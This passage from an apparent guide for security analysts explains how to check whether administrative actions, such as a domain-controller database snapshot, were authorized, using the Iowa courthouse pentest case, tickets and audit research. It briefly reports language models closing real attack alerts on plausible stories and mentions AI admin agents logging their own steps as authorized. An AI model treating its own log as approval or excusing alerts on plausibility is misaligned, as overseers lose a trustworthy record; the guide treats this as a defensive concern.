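A penetration test is an attack that an organization commissions on its own systems or buildings to find weaknesses. Before it starts, the client and the testing firm agree in writing on the targets, dates, methods and emergency contacts. The SOC may receive a summary of the agreement, but often it receives nothing because the client wants to see whether it will notice the attack. SOC analysts then need a contact outside the team who knows about every test and can confirm one quickly.

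A valid notice shows that a security test is under way, but an alert may still come from somebody else. An intruder can be active in the same week and use the same techniques, so a SOC that closes every alert during a test will close the intruder's too. Notices that list the testers' network addresses and accounts make it easier to identify who caused an alert. A careful testing firm also logs its actions and can tell the client whether it took, for example, a snapshot at 02:14.

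Errors in these notices usually concern scope. The test dates change, or a server on the target list belongs to a supplier or sister company that never agreed to the test. In Iowa in 2019, a sheriff jailed two testers after a disagreement about who could authorize a test of a building.

### Who is entitled to approve: the Dallas County courthouse

The administrators of Iowa's state courts had hired Coalfire, a Colorado security company, to test their computer systems and buildings. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the contract let the testers impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but not force doors open or subvert alarm systems.

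Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of Coalfire entered the Dallas County courthouse. They said they had found a door unlocked, closed it so that it locked, and then opened it with a plastic cutting board. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police. They gave the sheriff's deputies a letter that described the job and listed state employees who could confirm it. The deputies reached some of those employees and seemed satisfied. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says that the officers verified the two men's authorization and told them they were free to go.

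Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. One contact on the letter had not answered the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. Leonard thought using the cutting board broke the ban on forcing doors, and he accused the men of trying to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. He arrested them, and they spent nearly 24 hours in jail before being released on $100,000 bail.

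Nobody seriously disputed that the letter was genuine, but county officials called it invalid because the county, not the state, owned the courthouse, as KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins* reports. Leonard maintained that he controlled the courthouse and only he could authorize such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

The state gave the letter only weak support. Associated Press (2019) reported that month that the state's court administration said it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, not "forced entry into a building". The administration also apologized to the sheriffs and boards of two counties. A statement reposted in Security Boulevard's *The Beans Shall We Say Have Been Spilt* (2019) shows that the scope was hard to establish because the terms were spread over a list of requirements and assumptions,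 a service order, rules of engagement and a separate authorization for social engineering (deceiving people to gain access).

The state supreme court then hired a law firm to investigate this entry and an earlier one at the Polk County courthouse, as the Iowa Judicial Branch's *Iowa Supreme Court Hires Law Firm for Independent Investigation* announced. According to a later Associated Press (2019) story, the investigators found that the contract was ambiguous about entry after business hours and that neither side had acted deceptively or with ill intent. The worst failure, they found, was that the court administrators and Coalfire had not considered the effect on the counties, which provide security for their courthouses. The investigators concluded that the state courts appeared to manage security in the areas they oversee inside a county courthouse. Even with weeks to study the documents,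 they found it unclear whether that authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, a question the deputies had faced in the middle of the night.

According to Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security*, prosecutors reduced the charges from felony burglary to trespass in October 2019 and dropped them on 30 January 2020. The two men sued the county and the sheriff. Their lawyer announced in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026) that the defendants had agreed on 21 January 2026 to pay them $600,000. Under the terms Diaz describes, the county pays and the testers drop the lawsuit, so no court has ruled on who could approve the entry, although the testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized.

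An approval therefore has to come from someone with authority over both the asset and the kind of action. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company's testers had not understood that the state owned some things and the county owned others. He said the firm would typically accept a request from a client's chief security officer as enough to test certain network addresses, and that it was now asking when a lawyer should check. The security consultant Chris Nickerson faulted the testing industry for not teaching newcomers to ask whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree.

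Approval authority is also divided inside a company. Keller's team leader can approve her hours and the backup schedule, but the decision to copy the directory database may belong to the head of infrastructure, because a stolen copy would endanger every account. If a subsidiary runs its own domain controller, the parent company's head of infrastructure may have no say over it. In all these cases, Keller cannot approve her own request, even if the ticket system lets her click the button. The SOC needs a written rule on who may approve which actions on which systems, because without one, the name in an approver field is weak evidence that the action was authorized.

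Iowa's chief justice adopted such a rule for the courts' security tests. He ordered the administrators to consult local officials and have a lawyer review every contract. He also required the court administrator to approve contracts personally, with input from sheriffs and building security. He banned physical break-ins and entry outside business hours.

### Asset inventories and approved-tool lists

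To find out who may approve work on a server, an analyst usually starts with the asset inventory, because it should name the server's owner. NIST's inventory control, CM-8, requires an inventory that accurately reflects the system, includes every component, counts none twice and has enough detail for tracking. Each organization decides what further information it needs to hold someone accountable for a component, and how often to review the inventory. The current text of CM-8 appears in *Configuration Management*, published by FedRAMP, the US government programme that assesses cloud services. It comes from release 5.2.0 of the NIST catalogue, last modified on 11 May 2026.

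An inventory can therefore be long and orderly without naming anyone who could approve a snapshot. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-8* reproduces NIST's discussion of the control, which suggests recording software owners, version numbers, machine names and network addresses. The owner field matters most for authorization. In the government red-team case described earlier, the analysts closed a real alert after they could not identify the server's owner.

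Owner fields go out of date when people change jobs or teams merge, because the server keeps running and nobody has a pressing reason to correct them. Review dates give a rough idea of how old an error can become. Tarleton State University's *CM-8* requires staff to keep a current inventory but to review it only once a year, so an owner who left the day after a review could stay on the list for a year if nobody reported the change. Some cloud machines exist for only a few hours and disappear before an inventory scan finds them.

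An approved-tool list shows only whether the company accepts a program. NIST's closest control is CM-7, which is included in CSF Tools' *CM*. It requires organizations to configure systems to provide only essential capabilities and to prohibit or restrict specified software, services and functions. CM-11 adds rules for software that users install, and CM-14 blocks the installation of specified components that lack a digital signature the organization recognizes. None of these controls obstructs someone who misuses ntdsutil, because it comes with the domain controller's software, so no one has to install it, and the company already trusts Microsoft as a publisher.

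CISA wants administrators to define the responsible and permitted use of each administrative tool, enforce that definition as policy, and raise an alert when someone violates it. A detailed standing record like this is more useful for detecting forbidden activity than for confirming that permitted activity is legitimate. For ntdsutil, an entry might permit the backup team to run it on DC-02 and forbid everyone else. Keller's snapshot would satisfy that entry, but so would one taken by an intruder using her account. An approved remote-access program could likewise satisfy its own entry even if an intruder had installed it. But if a payroll clerk's account ran ntdsutil, the entry would show that the company did not allow it.

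### On-call schedules

Canale's models had on-call status in their context when they closed alerts for real attacks. On-call status makes an innocent explanation easy to write, because on-call engineers do log in at odd hours and run unusual commands under pressure.

An on-call shift gives an engineer the job of responding to urgent problems, usually with some freedom in how to solve them, so a reviewer needs to check whether there was a problem. If a failed disk woke Keller at 01:50, the paging system should have a record of the page and the incident system should have an entry for that fault. The entry may also show that a manager agreed to her taking a snapshot before replacing the disk. If DC-02 was healthy all night and nobody paged her, her shift gives no reason for the snapshot.

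Schedules are often wrong in small ways. Two engineers may swap a night shift by text message without updating the schedule, or a team spread over several countries may enter shifts in local time while the logs use another time zone. An analyst who finds Keller listed as off duty should therefore give that little weight. The analyst can still use the schedule to find a second person who may know why somebody was working on DC-02.

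### Registers of service accounts and automation

A service account is an account that a program uses to log in, such as the one a backup product uses each night. A service account register lists each account's program, owner, purpose and machines, and perhaps its schedule.

The register does not show who used the account on a given night. Several administrators may know its password, and an intruder who finds the password in a script can log in with it. CISA notes that remote management products can also run commands on every client in the network, including domain controllers, and need high privileges to do so. When an administrator starts a job from such a product, the log on DC-02 may show only the product's service account. The analyst has to check the product's job history to see which administrator started the job, and then look for an approval of it.

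Like inventory entries, these entries go out of date. The owner leaves the company, the account keeps rights it was given for a temporary project, or an engineer uses the account for a second script because it already works. After a few years, the register may still list "nightly backup" for an account that also restarts databases and creates users.

AI agents that administer systems belong in the same register. Such an agent is a language model that is given a task, such as freeing disk space on the backup servers, and chooses the commands itself. Its entry should list its owner, its accounts, the tools it can call, the systems it may access and the actions it needs a person's approval for before taking.

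Registration proves less about an agent's action than about a script's. A backup script runs much the same commands every night, so whoever approved it had a fair idea of what it would do. An agent may choose a step nobody foresaw, and a registration entry that allows "storage maintenance" does not establish whether the agent may first take a snapshot of a domain controller. The investigator needs the record of that task, showing who assigned it, the wording of the request and any steps a person approved along the way. A statement in the agent's own log that the step was authorized does not count as approval, because the agent has no authority to approve its own work.

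If the agent works through Keller's account, the server's log lists adm-keller for both her actions and the agent's. Giving each agent its own account avoids that confusion and lets the SOC apply different rules to that account.

### How complete the records are

The worked example assumed that 70% of harmless administrative work has a matching record. Published evidence on the real share is poor, but audits and surveys both show that records are often missing.

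The most detailed recent account is the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the US Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Inspector General. An accounting firm tested 24 major systems at 11 facilities and in the department's cloud between April and October 2025. The department had assigned about 95% of its network components to the systems they support, but many of the unassigned components were servers with significant or critical functions.

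A percentage of all devices can hide a gap like that because it counts workstations and servers equally. Suppose a company has 9,000 workstations and 1,000 servers, and its inventory lacks an owner for 500 of these machines. It can report 95% coverage, but if 300 of the 500 are servers, only 70% of its servers, where alerts about directory databases come from, have an owner on record.

The auditors also found software changes to mission-critical systems that had bypassed the standard change control procedures. Several systems lacked adequate reviews to ensure that staff made only authorized changes. In several instances, the documentation of who approved a user's access was inadequate. Many people who had left still had working accounts. The report doesn't give the number of changes that bypassed control, so it can't be used to estimate the share of work done without a ticket. The auditors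 also selected the 24 systems, and other organizations may do better or worse.

The department rejected all 19 recommendations and described its inventory process as robust, with no systemic deficiencies. It argued that its existing controls over changes were effective, but rated the remaining risk as moderate, citing the size and spread of its systems. The auditors replied that many of the measures the department listed did not fully address unauthorized changes. Since the department concedes some risk, the disagreement is mainly about how serious the gaps are.

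FedScoop reports that another federal audit found the US Small Business Administration had defined its security policies but not consistently implemented them in fiscal 2025. Asset management and configuration management were among the weak areas. An analyst who relied on such policies would expect a record for every change and wrongly treat each missing record as a warning.

Surveys give a rough estimate of how common undocumented changes are, but the best-known ones are old and come from Netwrix, which has a commercial interest because it sells software for auditing IT changes. Help Net Security's *Half of IT pros make undocumented changes to IT systems* reports that 57% of the 577 IT professionals Netwrix surveyed in 2014 had made undocumented changes that nobody else knew about. In Netwrix's *2014 State of IT Changes Survey*, about 60% of organizations claimed to have some kind of change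 management control. Netwrix's *2015 State of IT Changes Survey* reported that 70% of staff made undocumented changes from time to time.

These are shares of people, so you can tell very little from them about the share of changes made without a record. Suppose ten engineers make 100 changes each, and seven of them sometimes skip the paperwork. If each of the seven skips it once, 0.7% of the 1,000 changes have no record. If each skips it half the time, 35% do. Both cases fit the survey's 70%. The rise from 57% to 70% is not firm evidence of a trend, since different people may have answered each year.

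A SOC that wants to rely on tickets should therefore check how complete its own records are. It can take 100 actions in the server logs, all since confirmed by administrators as their own, and count how many had an approval dated before the action. Suitable cases would come from the reviews in NIST's optional enhancement CM-3(7), in which an organization periodically checks system changes for unauthorized ones. If 70 of the 100 have such an approval and the sample is random, the true share is probably between 60% and 78%. The SOC should count domain controllers separately, because the team that runs them may never open tickets, and one team barely affects the company's average.

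## Matching an observed action to a record

A company can have a ticket for almost every job its administrators do, and an analyst may still not know which ticket, if any, covers a particular command. Tickets contain people's names, server names and planned steps, while logs contain accounts, network addresses and programs. The analyst has to translate between them and then decide how much disagreement to accept. The procedure is:

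1. Resolve the account to a person or service, and the network address to a machine.
2. Retrieve every record that could cover this target at this time.
3. Compare each record with the action on six fields: actor, action, target, time, tool and origin.
4. List what the record leaves uncovered.
5. Return one of three outcomes: authorized, contradicted or unverified.

To follow these steps, the analyst needs more than the alert about Keller's snapshot. In the invented case, DC-02 logged this session:

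| Time on Wednesday | Account | Event on DC-02 |
|---|---|---|
| 02:09 | adm-keller | Remote login from address 10.20.4.17 |
| 02:14 | adm-keller | ntdsutil makes a snapshot of the Active Directory database in D:\restore |
| 02:31 | adm-keller | robocopy, a Windows copying tool, copies D:\restore to a share on the server FS-07 |
| 02:38 | adm-keller | Logout |

A share is a folder that other machines can open over the network. The copy at 02:31 is at least as serious as the snapshot, because anyone who can open the share may be able to obtain the password hashes. The alert concerns only the event at 02:14, and an analyst who looks for approval of that event alone will miss the copy, so the procedure has to cover the whole session.

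### Resolving the account and the address

The company's identity system shows that adm-keller is the administrator account of the employee Keller. The ticket system probably lists her under her everyday account or full name, so the analyst needs an identifier both systems share, such as an employee number. Matching on names alone fails when the company employs two Kellers.

Office networks usually assign an address to a machine for only hours or days. The analyst therefore needs to know which machine held 10.20.4.17 at 02:09, because a different one may hold it by morning. Here the network's assignment log shows ADM-WS-11, a workstation that the inventory lists as Keller's. In many companies, administrators have to connect through an intermediate machine called a jump server. In that case, DC-02 would log the jump server's address, and the analyst would have to find the original workstation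 in the jump server's login records.

Actions taken through a shared account are harder to trace to one person. If five engineers know the password for an account called "dcadmin", the log narrows the actor down to five people at best. Some companies keep such passwords in a vault that lends them to one engineer at a time and logs each loan. If the vault's log shows that Keller had the password from 02:00 to 03:00, the analyst can treat her as the actor. Without such a log, the actor remains unidentified. The analyst shouldn't pick whichever of the five has a ticket that night, because that would mean checking the ticket against an actor identified from the same ticket.

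An intruder with Keller's password also resolves to Keller, which is one reason to compare the origin of the session as well.

### Retrieving the candidate records

The analyst should search by target and time, and search broadly, because the comparison will eliminate wrong candidates but can't recover a record that the search missed. For DC-02, the analyst looks for records that list the server by name, alias or address, and for records that cover a group it belongs to, such as "all domain controllers". The search can extend a day either side of the action.

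Adding the person's name to the search would exclude useful records. If a colleague took over Keller's job at the last minute, a search for the colleague's name would miss the ticket that explains what he was doing. The ticket might not authorize him, but it would show the analyst whom to ask.

The search should also return rejected and cancelled requests. If the head of infrastructure refused the snapshot on Monday and somebody made it on Wednesday, the refusal is the most important record, and a search limited to approved tickets would miss it.

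### Comparing the six fields

| Field | The record covers the action if |
|---|---|
| Actor | It assigns the work to this person, or to a group this person belonged to at the time |
| Action | Its steps include this operation, or one of them cannot be done without it |
| Target | It lists this machine, or a group that included the machine when the approver agreed |
| Time | The action falls inside the approved window, allowing for clock error |
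| Tool | It lists this program, or the approved step normally uses it |
| Origin | The session came from a machine that the record, or a standing rule, allows for this work |

The action field takes the most judgment. A ticket might read "test recovery of Active Directory", while the log shows ntdsutil with a list of arguments. An analyst or a language model can reasonably conclude that a recovery test needs a copy of the database. But it is easy to slip from "this step requires a copy" to "a copy might be useful here", which is a judgment about plausibility rather than authorization. A good safeguard is to require whoever does the comparison to quote the line of the ticket that covers the operation.

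Clock errors and late work should be treated differently. Windows login servers by default reject machines whose clocks differ from theirs by more than five minutes, so a five-minute allowance is enough for most clock errors. An engineer still working at 04:40 under a ticket that ended at 04:00 has exceeded the two hours the approver agreed to, and the approver may have had a reason for that limit, such as a backup that starts at 04:00. The company can let engineers extend a ticket before it expires, which leaves a record of the extension. It could also accept short overruns on unimportant servers, but it should write that exception down in advance. Before comparing times, the company needs to convert them to one time zone, because a one-hour error can create a false match or hide a real one.

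Many ticket systems assign work to a team instead of a person. If a ticket goes to "Backup Engineering", any of the team's five members could match the actor field. That may be acceptable for restarting a test machine. For a copy of the directory database, the SOC can require an entry, made before the work started, in which one engineer accepted the task.

The membership of a target group can also change after approval. Suppose the head of infrastructure approves work on "all domain controllers" when there are four, and a fifth joins the group the next day. The ticket system may list the fifth server under the ticket although the approver never considered it.

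Records often omit the tool and the origin. If an empty field counted as a match, vaguer tickets would match more actions, but if every ticket had to include all six fields, almost nothing would be authorized. A workable compromise is to require the record itself to cover actor, action, target and time, and to let a standing rule cover the tool and origin. For instance, a policy that administrators must work from their assigned workstations would cover the origin of Keller's session.

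One record has to cover all the required fields of an action. If one ticket lets Keller work on DC-01 and another lets a colleague work on DC-02, the tickets together contain "Keller" and "DC-02", but nobody approved Keller's work on DC-02. Different actions in a session can match different records.

### From gaps to an outcome

For each action in the session, the analyst then notes which fields the best record doesn't cover. An action is authorized if an approved record covers every required field. It is contradicted if a record conflicts with it, for example because the approver rejected the request, the ticket forbids the step, or the company had suspended all changes that night. Everything else is unverified. If one record approves an action and another conflicts with it, the action is contradicted until someone with authority over both records resolves the conflict.

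When actions in a session have different outcomes, the alert should take the worst one. It should be contradicted if any action is contradicted, and otherwise unverified if any action is unverified. This rule is strict because an intruder who follows an approved snapshot with an unapproved copy needs only the copy to succeed.

### Three tickets for one snapshot

Suppose the search returns one ticket. The table compares three possible tickets, each approved by the head of infrastructure on Monday for Wednesday from 02:00 to 04:00.

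| | CHG-4101 | CHG-4102 | CHG-4103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Keller | Keller | Keller |
| Target | DC-02 | DC-01 | DC-02 |
| Snapshot step | ntdsutil snapshot of the Active Directory database on the domain controller | The same | The same |
| Copy step | Copy to the restore-test share on FS-07 | The same | None |
| Snapshot at 02:14 | Authorized | Unverified | Authorized |
| Copy at 02:31 | Authorized | Unverified | Unverified |
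| Outcome for the alert | Authorized | Unverified | Unverified |

CHG-4101 covers both actions if the share in the log is restore-test. A copy to another share on FS-07 would need its own approval, because different people may be able to open it.

In CHG-4102, the head of infrastructure approved a snapshot of DC-01, but no record covers the same job on DC-02. Keller may have logged in to the wrong server, or whoever wrote the ticket may have typed the wrong number. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that anyone approved the work on DC-02. The ticket doesn't contradict the action either, because approving work on one server doesn't forbid it on another.

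CHG-4103 authorizes the snapshot but not the copy. If the ticket had required the snapshot to stay on DC-02, the copy would contradict it. Because the ticket doesn't mention copying, the analyst can ask Keller and the head of infrastructure who approved moving the database to FS-07.

Software that searches for similar text would accept all three tickets if its pass mark were 80%. The log and the alert contain these 12 words and names: Keller, ntdsutil, snapshot, Active, Directory, database, domain, controller, DC-02, Wednesday, copy and FS-07. CHG-4101 contains all 12, CHG-4102 contains 11 and CHG-4103 contains 10. The ticket for the wrong server scores higher than the one that approves the snapshot.

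Raising the pass mark doesn't help, because legitimate tickets are often terse. A ticket that reads "Quarterly restore test, DC-02, Keller, Wednesday, see procedure 14" contains only 3 of the 12 terms, yet procedure 14 may list both steps exactly. Software that compares meaning instead of words would probably find this ticket, but it would also tend to treat DC-01 and DC-02 as nearly the same, since the sentences around them are identical. Text similarity can help find candidate tickets, but choosing between them requires comparing the fields.

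### How often an unrelated action matches by chance

A loose comparison may look harmless on any single alert. Its cost becomes visible when many tickets are open at once.

Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and 20 administrators, and 40 tickets are open at any moment. Each ticket covers a group of 50 servers, or 5% of the total. An intruder uses a random administrator's account on a random server. If p is the probability that one ticket covers this action and n is the number of open tickets, then:

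probability that at least one ticket matches = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the analyst checks only the server and the time, p is 0.05 and the probability of finding at least one matching ticket is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. On average, two open tickets cover any given server.

The table shows how the figure falls as the matching criteria become stricter, assuming that a team has five members and that the steps in one ticket in ten would include the intruder's action. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a match, again assuming that 70% of benign actions have a genuine record. The other 30% can match by chance, just as attacks can.

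| What must match, besides the time | One ticket | At least one of 40 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server group | 5% | 87% | 0.91 |
| Server group and assigned team | 1.25% | 40% | 0.48 |
| Server group and assigned person | 0.25% | 9.5% | 0.13 |
| Server group, assigned person and action | 0.025% | 1.0% | 0.014 |

A match on the server group alone has a ratio of 0.91, so it is weaker evidence than the plausible story in the earlier illustration, which had a ratio of 0.84. If the SOC connected its ticket system and required a ticket for every closure but matched only the server group, it would be slightly worse off than if it had asked for a plausible explanation. The bottom row has a ratio of about 1/70, as the illustration assumed for a matching record. To get evidence that strong from such broad tickets, the analyst has to check the person and the action as well as the server.

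Narrower tickets help as much as stricter matching. If each ticket covered one server instead of 50, a match on server and time alone would occur by chance in 3.9% of cases, and a match on server, person and action in 0.02%.

Generous time tolerances, by contrast, make chance matches more likely. An hour of slack at each end turns a two-hour window into a four-hour one, so about 80 tickets would count as open instead of 40. The probability of a chance match on server group and person then rises from 9.5% to 18%.

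The arithmetic assumes that tickets are spread evenly over servers, people and hours, but maintenance is concentrated on a few nights and a few systems. Keller's tickets mostly concern the servers she looks after, and an intruder who steals her account will probably use it on those servers. Chance matches should therefore be more common than the table suggests where tickets cluster, and rarer elsewhere.

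A SOC can measure how often its comparison matches actions to tickets by coincidence. It shifts the timestamps of a month of administrative actions forward by a week, then compares the actions with the tickets that were open at the new times. Apart from recurring jobs, any match is a coincidence. If 30% of the shifted actions match, the comparison is too loose, even if each match looks sensible.

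### Reconciling file changes with tickets

Companies have matched changes to approvals for years in a narrower field, file-integrity monitoring. The monitoring software records a baseline of important files and reports any difference from it. Tripwire's vendor page *Continuous PCI DSS Compliance* lists each file's hash, size, permissions and ownership as part of this baseline. The hash is a short value computed from the file's content, so changing one character produces a different hash.

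Someone then has to reconcile the reported differences with the change tickets. The easy way is to accept every change made on a server during its maintenance window, but this would also accept a malicious file that arrives while an engineer installs updates. A stricter way is to compare the new files with the hashes that the approved update should produce. A file with the expected hash has exactly the approved content, which is a far closer match than a ticket allows for typed commands. Any unmatched changes go to an investigator.

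Some of this is compulsory in the electricity industry. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the companies that run the power grid, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The current standard on configuration changes, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CIP-010-4 2.1*, requires companies to check for changes to the baseline at least every 35 days, and to document and investigate any unauthorized ones they find. Companies have 30 days after a change to update the baseline, according to myctrl.tools' *CIP-010-4 1.3*, so an approved change can look like a deviation during that time, and only the change record will show that it was approved.

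A successor is among the revised standards that the commission approved on 19 March 2026 and that take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, counts the standard on configuration changes among those with the most significant operational effects.

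NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires companies to authorize changes that alter the behavior of a security control. Change records that document the authorization count as evidence, including records that authorize a system to make changes automatically. For the systems with the highest impact on the grid, companies must also check for unauthorized changes every 35 days. The checks must cover at least one control in each of seven areas, including installed software, security logging, authentication methods and whether accounts are enabled. Companies must document and investigate what they find, and keep their evidence for three years.

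The monitoring duty applies "per system capability", so systems that are technically incapable of the monitoring are exempt. FERC (2026) was satisfied with the oversight and alternative protection in place when a company invokes this exception. Companies also decide which changes alter a security control, so two utilities can both comply while monitoring rather different things.

Businesses that handle payment cards follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its requirement 11.5.2, which WithPCI's *11.5.2 A change-detection mechanism* copies from version 4.0.1, calls for software that compares critical files at least weekly and alerts staff to unauthorized changes, additions and deletions. A separate requirement, listed in WithPCI's *11.6 Unauthorized changes on payment pages are detected and responded to*, covers payment pages as the customer's browser receives them,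 because criminals insert code there to steal card numbers. Requirement 11.5.2 doesn't specify how the business decides that a change is unauthorized. One way is to match changes against tickets, and the business decides how rigorous that matching is.

These rules support investigating an unexplained change even when nothing else about it looks wrong. They would do little about Keller's snapshot, which changes neither a security control nor the original file, and a weekly comparison is far too slow for a theft that takes half an hour. Comparing files before and after a change also doesn't identify who made it, so the actor field stays empty.

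### Explaining access to patient records

Hospitals have a problem closer to the SOC's. Doctors and nurses often need a patient's record without warning, so hospitals give many staff technical access to most records and look for misuse afterwards. Opening a record, like taking a snapshot, usually doesn't change the data.

In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) proposed finding the reason for each access in the hospital's own data. An explanation is a chain of links in the database from the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Dr. Dave opened Alice's record, the software looks for an appointment that lists them both. A longer chain might run from Alice to her appointment with Dr. Mike, and then to Dr. Dave, who works in Dr. Mike's department. Fabbri and LeFevre reject "Alice had an appointment with someone else" as an explanation because it doesn't connect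 her to Dr. Dave. Similarly, another engineer's ticket for DC-02 doesn't explain an action there, because it doesn't connect DC-02 to the engineer who acted.

Each type of chain is a template that can explain many accesses. The software can find templates by itself. It starts from the patient, adds one link at a time, and drops any chain that applies to fewer than 1% of accesses. This is safe because adding links never makes a chain apply to more accesses. An administrator then reviews the templates that reach an employee.

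Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. They started with tables of appointments, visits and documents, and later added laboratory, medication and radiology orders.

About 97% of accesses concerned a patient with some event in the data or were repeats by the same user. Four simple templates that also connected the patient to the user explained 90% of accesses. But one of the four covered any access by someone who had opened the same record before, and such repeats made up most of the log. Among first accesses, about 75% concerned a patient with an event, but the templates based on appointments, visits and documents explained only 11%. The gap came mainly from staff such as nurses, who work on a case without being listed in the appointment.

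The researchers filled the gap by grouping employees who tended to open the same patients' records, assuming that these employees work together. With these inferred teams, the templates explained over 94% of all accesses on the last day of the week.

They also measured false explanations with a test much like the shifted tickets. They created a fake log of the same size by pairing users and patients at random, then counted how many of those pairs the templates explained. Precision was the share of explained accesses that were real. With broad teams and the appointment, visit and document data, it was about 93% for first accesses, or roughly one fake access explained for every 13 real ones. When they added the laboratory, medication and radiology data, precision fell to 66%, or about one fake for every two real. On the last day, chains of two links explained 34% of first accesses, while chains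 of four explained 73% with lower precision. More data and looser links explained more real accesses but also more fake ones, as broad tickets do.

Random pairs of user and patient are an easy test, because fewer than one in a thousand possible pairs occurred in the real log. Employees who snoop don't choose patients at random. A nurse who looked up a celebrity on her own ward would have an explanation, because she works with the celebrity's doctor. The repeat template is weaker still, because an employee who has snooped in a record once has an explanation for opening it again. In the terms used for Keller's snapshot, this template shows that an access is typical. Even an appointment is a documented reason for opening a record, not an approval, although the difference is small in a hospital because treating a patient normally entitles a doctor to see the record.

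Later work comes largely from the same researchers. *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2012) added patients' diagnoses as another source of reasons for access. According to a slide in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), the method filters out 95% to 99% of accesses, but the slide promotes Maize Analytics, the company that grew out of the research. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) still cites the original 94%, and criticizes early work in the field for studying single providers and lacking validated metrics. No independent team appears to have repeated the Michigan measurement.

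*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda, Malin, Fabbri and colleagues, 2018) is the most useful follow-up for a SOC because it examined accesses that already looked suspicious. It applied rules that flag risky behavior, such as opening a co-worker's or relative's record, to a week of accesses, 8 million in total. Five simple reasons explained between 16% and 43% of the flagged accesses. This doesn't refute the 94%, which covered all accesses and relied on more templates. But an alert resembles a flagged access more than an average one, so a SOC that can match most of its administrators' work to a record should expect to match a smaller share of its alerts.

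## What to do when no record is found

A SOC will therefore often search for a record and find nothing. For example, an analyst might search for tickets, access grants and refusals that cover Keller's session on DC-02 and get an empty list. That is a good reason to keep looking, but in the illustration with 10,000 alerts, about 60 of every 61 alerts without a record were harmless. An empty list isn't reassuring either, although Tsegai and colleagues found that language models often treat it that way.

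The list can be empty for four reasons:

- Nobody approved the work. An intruder may have done it, or Keller may have acted on her own initiative. The company may also never have required approval for a snapshot.
- Somebody approved the work but didn't write it down. The head of infrastructure may have said yes over the phone.
- A record exists, but the search missed it. The ticket may list DC-02 under an old name or sit in a supplier's ticket system.
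- The record will come later, because Keller was repairing a fault and the emergency procedure lets her do the paperwork afterwards.

The log on DC-02 looks the same in all four cases. A better search can find a missed record, the approver can confirm an unwritten approval, and an emergency ticket should appear within a day or so. If no approval turns up, probably nobody approved the work, but either Keller or an intruder could have done it.

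### Searching again, then asking

The analyst can work through the possibilities in this order:

1. Check that the search worked, then widen it once.
2. Ask the system's owner whether they approved the action.
3. Ask the person whose account acted whether they did it.
4. Hold the alert open until a fixed deadline.
5. Escalate if the deadline passes without confirmation, or as soon as somebody denies the action.

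A search can return nothing because the ticket system was down or because the analyst's account can't see restricted tickets. The analyst can quickly test the search by looking for a ticket that certainly exists, such as the one for last month's upgrade of DC-02.

The SOC should define the wider search in advance. It might cover the server's old names, the ticket systems of suppliers and subsidiaries, and a week either side of the action instead of a day. The comparison on the six fields stays just as strict. A ticket for the following Wednesday doesn't authorize this Wednesday's snapshot, but it shows who planned one, and the analyst can ask that person whether the date changed. One wider search is enough, because an analyst who keeps relaxing the terms until something fits will eventually find a ticket that matches by coincidence.

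The inventory should name the owner. Elastic's security team automates this lookup for its own alerts with a workflow that finds the owner of a workstation or cloud account before any agent reads the alert. For DC-02, the analyst needs the person authorized to approve copying the directory database, in this case the head of infrastructure.

It is better to ask him whether he approved a snapshot of the database on DC-02 before 02:14 on Wednesday, who was going to make it, where the copy was to go, and when he agreed. If he is asked only "Is this okay?", he may imagine a good reason, as the analyst could have done alone. If he names Keller and FS-07 without prompting, he probably knew about the job. His written answer then becomes the missing record, and the SOC marks it as written afterwards.

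The analyst asks the owner before Keller because an intruder may be reading Keller's mail. If Keller is misusing her own access, the question also warns her that the SOC has noticed. When the matter is urgent, the analyst can take the first steps to limit the damage and then ask both at once.

### While the alert stays open

How long the SOC can wait depends on what an intruder could do in the meantime. The deadlines in the table are examples.

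| | Remote command on a test machine | Snapshot of the directory database |
|---|---|---|
| How the SOC asks | By chat, in working hours | By phone, at any hour, with the on-call manager as a substitute |
| Deadline | End of the next working day | 15 minutes |
| Meanwhile | The work continues and the SOC keeps the logs | The SOC suspends adm-keller, ends its session and preserves the logs |
| If nobody confirms | The alert joins the queue for investigation as unverified | The SOC treats it as an intrusion |

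In the invented session, 17 minutes pass between the snapshot and the copy to FS-07. If the SOC waits half an hour for a reply before acting, the database will already be on FS-07. Suspending the account at once could prevent the copy. If the copy has already happened, the SOC should also close the share and find out who opened it.

The immediate step should be easy to reverse. Suspending one administrator account leaves DC-02 running, but disconnecting a domain controller can stop employees from logging in, so disconnection needs stronger evidence. If Keller is in the middle of a repair, suspending her account prolongs the outage, so the SOC needs a way to restore her rights within minutes.

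OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender’s Window* that models triage almost all of the company's initial security alerts. OpenAI is connecting detections to "bounded automated responses" and keeps people responsible for the decisions with the greatest impact. Briefly suspending one account could be such a response.

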